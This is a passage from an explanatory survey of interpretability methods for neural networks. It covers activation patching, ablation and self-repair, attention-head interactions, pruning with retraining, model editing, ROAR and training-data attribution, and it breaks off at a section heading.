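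Activation patching measures total effects by copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the city. Each activation has to be tested in a separate run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

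Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient of the behaviour

The gradient includes effects that pass through later components, so the method is meant to estimate the total effect. Like an influence function, it extrapolates linearly from a single point. Suppose a behaviour equals an activation up to 2 and stays at 2 beyond that. Changing the activation from 5 to 0 lowers the behaviour by 2, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimated change is zero.

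### The replacement value

Ablating a component means replacing its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a data set, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. Optimal ablation uses a constant chosen to do the least damage to average performance, so that the remaining damage reflects lost information more than an unusual input to later layers.

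Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why these methods can disagree. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. For a neuron that influences the verdict, they place any replacement value *v* on a scale:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

The neuron's activation is *a* on the original statement and *a*′ on its partner, and *m* is the midpoint of the two. A dose λ of 1 gives the original activation, 0 gives the midpoint and −1 gives the partner's activation.

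Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −4, which pushes the neuron four times as far past the midpoint as the false statement does. If the activations were 1 and −1, zero ablation would give a dose of 0 and remove the signal. Mean ablation has a similar problem when the paired activations are close together. If the data-set mean is 4.5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 for activations of 5 and 3, but a dose of 5 for activations of 4.1 and 3.9, which makes the signal five times as strong.

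The measured effect of removing a component also changes with what replaces it. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected small sets of attention heads that affect how the language model Pythia-410M responds to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros removed 66–92% of that response, depending on the order of the symbols. In a separate run that tried eight replacement methods, the least effective method for each order removed 52–81%. The two runs differed in numerical precision and other settings, so the replacement method may not explain the whole gap.

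The result also depends on which prompt supplies the background. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), noising means running the original prompt with one component's output copied from an altered prompt, and denoising means running the altered prompt with that component's original output restored. In the "either" game, noising A has no effect because B is still there, while denoising A restores all 10 units. In the "both" game, noising A removes all 10 units and denoising A restores none.

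Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of several models by noising and by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural. On the Mary and John task, indirect object identification (IOI), the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. Noising is a form of resample ablation, so a ranking from denoising can be almost useless for predicting the effects of ablation when the original and altered prompts differ a lot.

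### The Hydra effect

In 2022, researchers ablated the attention heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small and found that other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct score with how far the top answer's logit fell after ablation. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output from another prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

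For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct score implied, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures had a low correlation except in the late layers. Ablating the earliest layers had large effects, although their direct scores were close to zero.

McGrath and colleagues then recalculated every layer's direct score after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer with a direct score of 1 typically lowered the logit by about 0.3.

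The compensation was quite regular at some layers. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. An analyst could forecast the effect of ablation at that layer reasonably well by multiplying its direct scores by a constant. The constant differed between layers, though, so comparing direct scores across layers could still be misleading.

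### Causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. They found self-repair across these models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts it overcorrected, so that ablating a head that favoured the answer made the answer more likely.

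Rushing and Nanda identified two reasons why ablating a head can lower the logit by less than the head's direct score. The first is the final normalisation, which divides the sum of the components' outputs by a scale factor. Suppose the outputs add up to 10 in the answer's direction, with 2 of that coming from one head, and the scale factor is 2. The logit is 5, and the head's direct score is 1. If ablating the head shrinks the residual stream and lowers the scale factor to 1.8, the new logit is 8/1.8, or about 4.4. The logit falls by only 0.6, even though the other components' outputs haven't changed. The second reason, which they call anti-erasure, is that a small number of neurons normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is ablated.

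Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the apparent response is opposition that was already there. Instead of deleting a neuron that carries the verdict, they changed its dose in steps and measured what later units contributed at each step. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. They found roughly straight lines instead:

contribution = constant + γλ

If the constant is 1 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the original model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +3 at a dose of −1. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In each model, lines fitted to three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the results at other doses.

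A fixed slope is useful for prediction because it is a property of the network that an analyst can estimate before ablating anything. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to measure how closely each later unit's input matched what the neuron writes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and from units chosen because they write words related to truth. The straight-line relationships also hold only within the natural range of activations, and setting an activation to zero can take it outside that range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment, so its importance seems to depend on the task.

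Some opposition between layers occurs on almost any text. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The strength of this correction depends on the previous layer's output. If a layer adds 1 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 0.3 in response, the first layer's direct score is 1, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.7. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so the self-repair that researchers have studied there must have another cause.

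Fine-tuning can change how much a model compensates for an ablated component, which is called self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name-copying head grew steadily as a model was fine-tuned on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, until it shifted abruptly. A forecast of an ablation's effect that was accurate before fine-tuning may therefore be wrong afterwards.

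### Repair in larger models

The most detailed recent measurements come from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. On the IOI task, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result into separate terms:

fall in logit difference = direct score removed − reduced suppression − backup − normalisation

Reduced suppression comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give, and that lower it less after the ablation. Backup is the net change in what all the other components contribute. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression, 0.51 from backup and the rest from normalisation.

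They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough heads to remove a direct score of about 0.8.

| Model | Direct score removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
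| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, ablating heads that favoured the right name slightly increased the model's preference for it. In the larger models, ablating such heads reduced that preference by most of their direct score. The results differ partly because the suppressing heads subtract 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model has more suppression that ablation can reduce.

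When Gupta and colleagues also prevented the suppressing heads and the main backup heads from responding, the fall in the 410M model was 0.73. This is close to the direct score of 0.80, which confirms that these heads did most of the repair. In the 12B model, the same intervention increased the fall from 0.58 to 1.02. Larger models therefore still have protective responses, but other changes partly cancel them.

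These results are a reason not to use one correction factor everywhere. Chinchilla restored about 70% when whole layers were ablated in a factual task, while a Pythia model of almost the same size restored 32% when selected heads were ablated in a name task. Pruning or compressing a large model could also do more damage than tests on a small model suggest. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the retrieval heads at low precision, the share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model.

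An ablation can have a small effect even without repair. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. They ablated six heads at a time, using three different scores to choose them. The classifier's F1 score fell by at most 0.015 from about 0.91. Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensated, but the decision may instead depend on many heads that each contribute a little. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the other heads' contributions after the ablation.

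Not every behaviour has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated its search on the remaining connections. It found no strong, compact replacement, although the search could have missed one spread over many connections.

### Finding dormant backups

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), ablating all three lowered the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The heads behave much like A and B in the "either" game.

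Gong and colleagues prove that in the undamaged model, a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and zero ablation effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based only on these quantities can distinguish the two. Their method, CoAx, measures each head's ablation effect with and without the main heads present, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the "either" game, ablating B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 10 once A is gone. In general, the change in effect is the sum of all the interactions between the head being tested and the heads already removed.

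They tested how well different scores ranked the eight known backups above the other heads. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Score | Backups ranked above other heads |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| Change in an improved attribution-patching score | 0.938 |

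The method in the last row also uses gradients, but compares them before and after removing the main heads. It does almost as well as CoAx, so attribution patching failed mainly because it was computed only on the undamaged model. An analyst still has to know which heads to remove first. Other three-head removals that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40.

### Scores that do predict ablation

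Some component scores predict the effects of ablation well, especially when the score and the ablation concern the same route through the network. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) calculates an interaction score from a single run. The score measures how strongly a component's output changes where later attention heads attend or what inputs later MLP neurons receive.

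To test the scores, they subtracted a component's output from the input to either later attention layers or later MLP layers, leaving its direct path to the final logits intact. They then measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In Pythia-6.9B, across 156 of these knockouts, the rank correlation between the scores and this damage within layers was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP layers. Across models from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. Comparing components within a layer rules out that the scores only distinguish early layers from late ones. But the effects overall spanned four to five orders of magnitude, and heads of similar importance would be harder to rank.

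Chen and colleagues found that a related credit score was high for first-layer components of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, but about as high on control prompts without the repeated name. Components known to perform the task were among the main contributors much less often on the control prompts, by 30–70 percentage points in some layers. A high score on the task can therefore be misleading, and subtracting the scores on matched control prompts can remove credit for work that the model does on every prompt.

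#### Adding up the scores of several heads

Pruning usually removes many heads at once, so it matters whether the sum of their scores predicts the effect of removing them together. Li and colleagues tested this in Pythia-410M with prompts containing 200 symbols, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs. They measured how much the model's preference between two unrelated answer words changed when the counts were reversed, and gave each head a direct score for this change. They then drew 500 sets of heads for each ordering of the symbols and compared each set's summed score with the effect of ablating the whole set.

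The summed scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with the ablation effects, depending on the ordering, so they explained 71–85% of the variance. The correlation was lower, 0.76 to 0.88, for patching in average outputs from the opposite count. As with the linear datamodeling score, a high correlation doesn't mean the forecasts are the right size. If later layers restored exactly 70% of every loss, the correlation would be perfect but the forecasts would be too large.

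Li and colleagues also prove that the forecast error for a set is at most ε, a bound on how far normalisation and the responses of later components move the output away from the sum. The theorem guarantees a good forecast only if ε is small, which the architecture alone does not ensure. Their selection method therefore ablates each candidate head together with those already chosen. In follow-up tests on small pools of heads, 17–31% of the possible additions made the combined result worse, so choosing the heads with the highest individual scores would not reliably give the best set.

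Ablating the selected heads also had some effect on a different task, in which the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states more of the reports supported. Ablating eight heads chosen on the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports themselves. Scores from one kind of prompt can thus identify heads that matter on another, but ablating those heads had only about half the effect of ablating heads chosen on the second task.

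#### Fitting scores to random ablations

COAR, introduced by Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, learns its scores from ablations, the same intervention the scores are meant to predict. It ablates many random subsets of components, records the output each time, and fits one coefficient per component. It then predicts the effect of ablating a new subset by summing the coefficients of the components in it. This is the component version of a datamodel, and it takes far less compute because no model needs retraining. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit models' behaviour without further training.

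The forecasts should be most reliable for subsets like those used in the fitting. Suppose each random subset ablates 10% of the components, and two heads back each other up as in the "either" game. Each head then gets a coefficient of 1, so the predicted loss from ablating both is 2, but the true loss is 10. The predicted loss from ablating only one is 1, which is much closer to the true loss of 0.

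### Shapley values and interactions between heads

Researchers can also apply the Shapley formula to neurons (Neuron Shapley) or attention heads. The value function is the model's performance when only some of the components are active, so the scores depend on the value that replaces an ablated component's output. The scores also average over many networks with most of their components ablated, much as Data Shapley averages over small training sets.

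A formula in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly which interactions a Shapley value leaves out. With the Fourier coefficients *c*(*S*) from the earlier analysis of datamodels, where each component counts as +1 if active and −1 if ablated, the Shapley value of component *i* is:

φ(*i*) = 2 Σ *c*(*S*) / |*S*|

The sum includes only sets that contain *i* and have an odd number of members. It therefore excludes the coefficient for a pair of heads, which is why the "either" and "both" games have the same Shapley values.

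ProxySPEX estimates the interactions themselves:

1. Ablate random subsets of heads and measure the model's performance each time.
2. Fit a set of small decision trees that predict performance from which heads are active.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
4. Use these coefficients to search for the heads whose joint removal should do the least damage.

Testing every possible interaction would take far too many runs. The trees make the search manageable because large interactions usually come with large effects for smaller subsets of the same parts. Butler and colleagues observed this pattern when they masked words and image patches. The method may miss interactions that do not follow the pattern.

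One experiment used ProxySPEX, which accounts for interactions between components, to choose which attention heads to prune from three early, three middle or three late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same number of heads left, the pruned models answered more high-school history test questions correctly than models pruned using additive scores fitted to the same kind of data. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. Interactions explained more of the variation in accuracy in the late layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing one cannot change the output of another. Their interaction must come from how later steps use their combined output, or from measuring accuracy, which changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

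#### Choosing a benchmark

Benchmarks for attribution scores often use a removal test, which checks that performance falls without the highest-scoring parts, and a retention test, which checks that performance survives with only those parts. Jantsch and colleagues apply both to input words, and both also work for components. The tests can disagree when components are redundant. In the "either" game, a score that selects only A fails the removal test because B remains, but passes the retention test because A is enough. In the "both" game, the same score passes the removal test but fails the retention test because A alone is not enough. The removal test is the relevant one for someone who plans to switch a component off, since only that test resembles ablation.

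Some benchmarks use small transformers that researchers compile from a program, so they know in advance what each component does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction between single components and the rest of the network in 99 of them. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, which keeps the components' effects separate. An attribution score can therefore perform very well on such a benchmark without accounting for the interactions that make ablation hard to predict in trained language models.

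## Training again after a component is removed

Ablation measures how much a trained network uses a component. It can't show whether the network could learn to do without that component, because further training can move its function to the parts that remain. For example, suppose a network with weights *a* and *b* outputs *ax* + *bx* and is trained to output 3*x*. If the random initial weights are *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, gradient descent raises both equally, since both multiply the same input, and stops at *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 0.5. Ablating *a* (setting it to zero) then removes five sixths of the output, which is its share. But if training resumes with *a* held at zero, *b* rises to 3 and the network is as accurate as before.

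Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, draw the same distinction for input features. A feature is irrelevant to a fitted function if changing it never changes the output. It is irrelevant to prediction if this difference is zero:

(lowest expected loss without the feature) − (lowest expected loss with it)

The weight *a* matters in the first sense but not in the second. A component score computed on a finished network measures importance in the first sense, while a forecast about retraining concerns the second. The second sense covers only what the best possible network could do, and training may not find that network.

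### Relearning after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and resumed fine-tuning. The table gives the F1 score for all types of name, averaged over three runs.

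| Stage | DistilBERT, top-ranked neurons | DistilGPT2, top-ranked neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs later | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs later | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

Within two epochs of further training, DistilBERT regained 98% of the performance it had lost to the ablation. The ablation effect was very large, but it was almost useless for predicting how the model would perform after a little more training.

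The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Pruning random neurons did over four times as much damage as pruning the top-ranked ones, so the ranking failed to predict even the immediate effect of removal. The retrained models ended up better than the original, which suggests that the original had not finished learning the task. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be ordinary learning, and training the intact model for eight more epochs would show how much.

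The experiment also removed far more than one concept. In DistilBERT, the F1 score fell by about 95% for place names and 96% for names of all types. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can recover from heavy damage than that a particular concept will return.

Lo and colleagues also examined where the concept moved. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. In GPT-2, these neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. The measure ranks neurons against others in the same model, so some neurons will always rank highest. It can therefore show where the strongest responses are, but not how much of the concept has moved.

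Neurons that began responding to place names after retraining had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". If this pattern is general, an analyst could look for likely replacements before pruning, but Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose.

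A model may not recover when it is retrained after losing a component. The earlier examples of small recurrent networks and simulated brain networks show that recovery depends on what retraining can change and when the damage occurs, so a component can be unnecessary at the start but hard to replace later.

Some pruning methods train the network while removing components, so the remaining ones can adapt. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a method from 2019 that gives each attention head a mask and adds a training penalty for open masks. The other heads can adjust as masks close, and the heads that remain are those whose contribution still outweighs the penalty after this adjustment. For an engineer who will retrain a pruned model, this result is more relevant than a list of single-head ablation effects.

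### Editing where a fact seems to be

Researchers often test a claim about where a behaviour is located by editing the model there. A successful edit shows that a change at that place is enough to alter the behaviour, but changes at other places might work equally well. In the two-weight network, for example, an engineer who wants an output of 5*x* can add 2 to either weight, whatever its share.

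Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing with weight editing in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located 652 facts by causal tracing, a form of denoising. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", this method adds noise to the words "The Space Needle", which makes the correct answer less probable, and then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers. A layer's tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns. The researchers then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one, doing this separately at each of nine layers.

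The ROME paper chose which layers to edit partly from average tracing results, but for individual facts, tracing did not usefully predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

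Like any share of variance, these percentages need careful interpretation. Edits achieved over 96% of the possible change, on average, at every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% must therefore come from failures at the last layer, and there was little variation elsewhere for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer alone then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is the task most like tracing. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layers worked better than using tracing to choose the layers.

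Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit to 16 heads, chosen because their activations distinguished true from false answers, worked much better than the same kind of edit to 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the layers. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found that five were each enough on their own.

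The same problem arises in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that targeting the weights selected by localization methods is not what makes unlearning succeed. It also warns against judging one localization method by its agreement with another, since both could be wrong. Its own test fixes which weights will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on the data, so researchers have a known answer to compare with. Where knowledge is stored may still matter less than how much it overlaps with the model's other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. In models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate, unlearning removed the target knowledge with less damage to the rest.

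### Removing input features before retraining

The best-known test that combines removal with retraining concerns input features. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train an image classifier and score every pixel of every image, in both the training and the test data.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
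3. Train new classifiers from random initial weights on the altered images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If a score is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing random pixels does. Retraining matters because a classifier that was never trained on images with blanked-out pixels may fail just because they look strange. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original classifier was 76.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of pixels were replaced, but classifiers trained on such images reached 63.5%. An ablation-style test, which skips retraining, would have suggested that the replaced pixels were indispensable.

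Three widely used scores, including the plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, did worse than random removal on all three data sets. They also did no better than an edge detector that ignores the classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random removal.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one that produced the scores. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been redundant, as when a bird's head and wing each identify the species. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR therefore mostly measures whether a score finds the key features of the data set. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, ROAR measures relevance to the best predictor,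 while the scores describe one fitted function.

Later work shows that a method can do well on ROAR without using any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) replaced half of each bird photograph in a collection. Retrained classifiers were 71% accurate when the replaced pixels were scattered at random but only 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle, though neither choice depends on the classifier. Blurring a map of scores makes the removed areas more block-like and can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A later variant of the test, ROAD, had the same weakness. This weakness may explain part of the earlier success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

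ROAR is a poor test of how an existing classifier reaches its decisions, but it is still a direct test for someone who plans to train a new classifier without certain pixels.

### Changing the data that form a component

Researchers can also leave the component in place and remove the training examples that seem to produce it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

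Chen and colleagues use an influence function narrowed to the behaviour of one attention head. It estimates each training sample's effect on how strongly that head raises the logit of the right token in random sequences that repeat. The formula includes only the head's own weights, so it leaves out the effect of training data on earlier components that supply the head with information. The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, and scored all the training samples from the period when the head was forming, about a million in the smallest model. They then repeated training with the original seeds and data order, and either ignored roughly the highest-scoring 10% of samples or inserted extra copies of them.

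Ignoring these samples delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect, so the scores correctly predicted the direction of the change. But removing the samples mostly changed when the head formed, and the heads eventually reached similar strength in all the runs. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples had up to half of the total influence, but this share did not predict how much strength the head would lose without them.

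The reason seems to be redundancy in the data. The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters, but ordinary text also repeats phrases. An induction head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples during the period they studied.

The models' ability to use earlier text for prediction rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but they allow for other explanations. For example, repetitive data could strengthen the heads and the ability separately.

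In the largest model, induction also shifted between heads. After one intervention, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while the scores of others rose. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1, and most changed in the same direction. A researcher who tracked only the weakened head in the largest model could wrongly conclude that the model was losing its ability to copy patterns, when other heads were taking over the copying.

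### Counterparts in other runs

Forecasting a fresh training run is also difficult because a component's position doesn't determine its role. In a standard transformer layer, swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The initial weights of every head in the layer come from the same random distribution, so each head is equally likely to end up with any given role. Suppose exactly one of a layer's 12 heads becomes an induction head in every run, and ablating it lowers some behaviour by 6, while ablating any other head has no effect. Averaged over seeds, the ablation effect at each position is 0.5, so a correct score of 6 for head 10 in one run doesn't help predict that head's effect in the next.

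Researchers therefore have to match heads by what the heads do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares how strongly heads attend from each word to each other word, because these patterns, unlike weights, can be compared directly between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines whether heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar times and places in nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model. Such heads could well arise in similar layers and at similar times across seeds, even though their position within a layer is arbitrary.

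Finding a counterpart in every run would support the prediction that switching off the matching head in a new model will have a similar effect. It would not show that a model needs such a head to learn the behaviour. In the two-weight network, every run has a dominant weight, *a* in some runs and *b* in others, but a network built with only one of the weights learns the task just as well. To find out whether a role is necessary, an experimenter has to block it throughout training, whichever component takes it on, and see whether the behaviour still develops.

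Forecasts about the kind of data that produces a role seem to carry over better from one model to another. Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate text with the same repetitive patterns as the highest-scoring samples from the 14-million-weight model. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10–16% in all four models. In the 160-million-weight model, text based on that model's own highest-scoring samples raised the score by only 3%.

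## Indirect tests for models too large to retrain

To check a forecast about removing pretraining data, researchers have to pretrain the model again without it, usually several times, because results vary between seeds. For a large language model, this costs far more than most research groups can afford. Rosser and Lee could test their scores on OLMo 3 because they reran only a shortened version of its fine-tuning. Researchers who study pretraining data mostly rely on substitutes. They retrain a smaller model, train the finished model a little further, make it unlearn the data, or build a model with parts they can switch off.

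### Small proxy models

A proxy is a small model that researchers train in place of a large one. It is good evidence if a change in data affects both models in the same direction, and if researchers can work out the size of the effect on the large model from the effect on the small one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten data sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from automatic selection methods.

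The largest models had 760 million weights. The main proxies had 57 million and used 175 times less compute. The table shows how well the small models' loss predicts the large models' loss across the ten data sets, measured by the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

| Test set | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 99% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 99% |
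| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 97% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 97% |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 89% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 65% |

Proxies could be informative even about tasks they could not do. On HellaSwag, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still closely tracked those of the large models. Proxies with 40 million weights, trained with 370 times less compute than the largest models, were unreliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA but still worked well on the other four test sets. A researcher would need at least a few large training runs to find out which behaviours a given proxy can forecast.

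These correlations come from replacing the entire data set, which can change the loss a lot. Suppose the large models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 across data sets and typically fall 0.05 away from the fitted line. The line then explains 99% of the variation. But if deleting some documents changes the loss by 0.005, the typical error is ten times the effect the researcher wants to predict.

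In another experiment, closer to deletion, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict how the largest classifier would respond to training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the largest classifier's own scores had an LDS of about 0.21, and scores from a classifier 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. The smaller classifier's scores were almost as accurate, but even the large model's own scores predicted poorly. They blame current attribution methods and the randomness of training, and warn that better methods might be more sensitive to differences in model size.

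Proxies can also help choose training data. Khaddaj and colleagues used scores from smaller language models to select data for a 760-million-weight model. For every proxy size they tried, the large model performed much better than it did with randomly selected data, though the benefit started to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. Much smaller proxies could still forecast the effect of replacing a whole data set, so ranking individual examples seems to need a closer match in size. The researchers did not test the much wider gap between an academic proxy and a commercial model.

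### Training the finished model further

The further-training test that Wei and colleagues propose is for people who have only the finished model, without the training algorithm or saved copies from earlier stages of training. It gives this measure of the model's sensitivity to an example:

sensitivity = average of [*f* after further training without the example − *f* after further training on all the data]

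Here *f* is the behaviour, and both runs start from the finished model. Subtracting the second term removes the change that extra training would cause with every example present. The average is over different random orders of the data.

If the loss has a single lowest point and further training reaches it, this measure agrees with leave-one-out retraining, because the starting point doesn't affect where training ends. In a deep network, the starting point does affect the result. Suppose a chatbot has learned "little goblin" from 500 replies and now predicts the phrase with near certainty in those contexts. The replies then produce almost no gradient for the phrase, so leaving them out of further training changes little. The chatbot may keep using the phrase, even if a model trained from scratch without those replies would never learn it. Low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that an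 example had little effect on the original training.

Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods against this standard on tabular, image and text data. The methods that only compare the gradient of the training example with the gradient of the behaviour sometimes forecast a short period of further training very well, but they became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions, which also use the curvature of the loss, were more consistent but never matched the simpler methods' best results.

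The earlier formula for the effect of *K* training steps may explain why the simpler methods get worse. Over the first few steps, an example's effect grows roughly in proportion to *K* in every direction, so the gradients alone are enough to estimate it. Later, the effect levels off in directions of high curvature but keeps growing in flatter ones. The formula doesn't explain why influence functions failed to catch up, a result that surprised Wei and colleagues.

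Their measure is most directly useful to someone who plans to continue training a published model on the same kind of data.

### Unlearning as a stand-in for retraining

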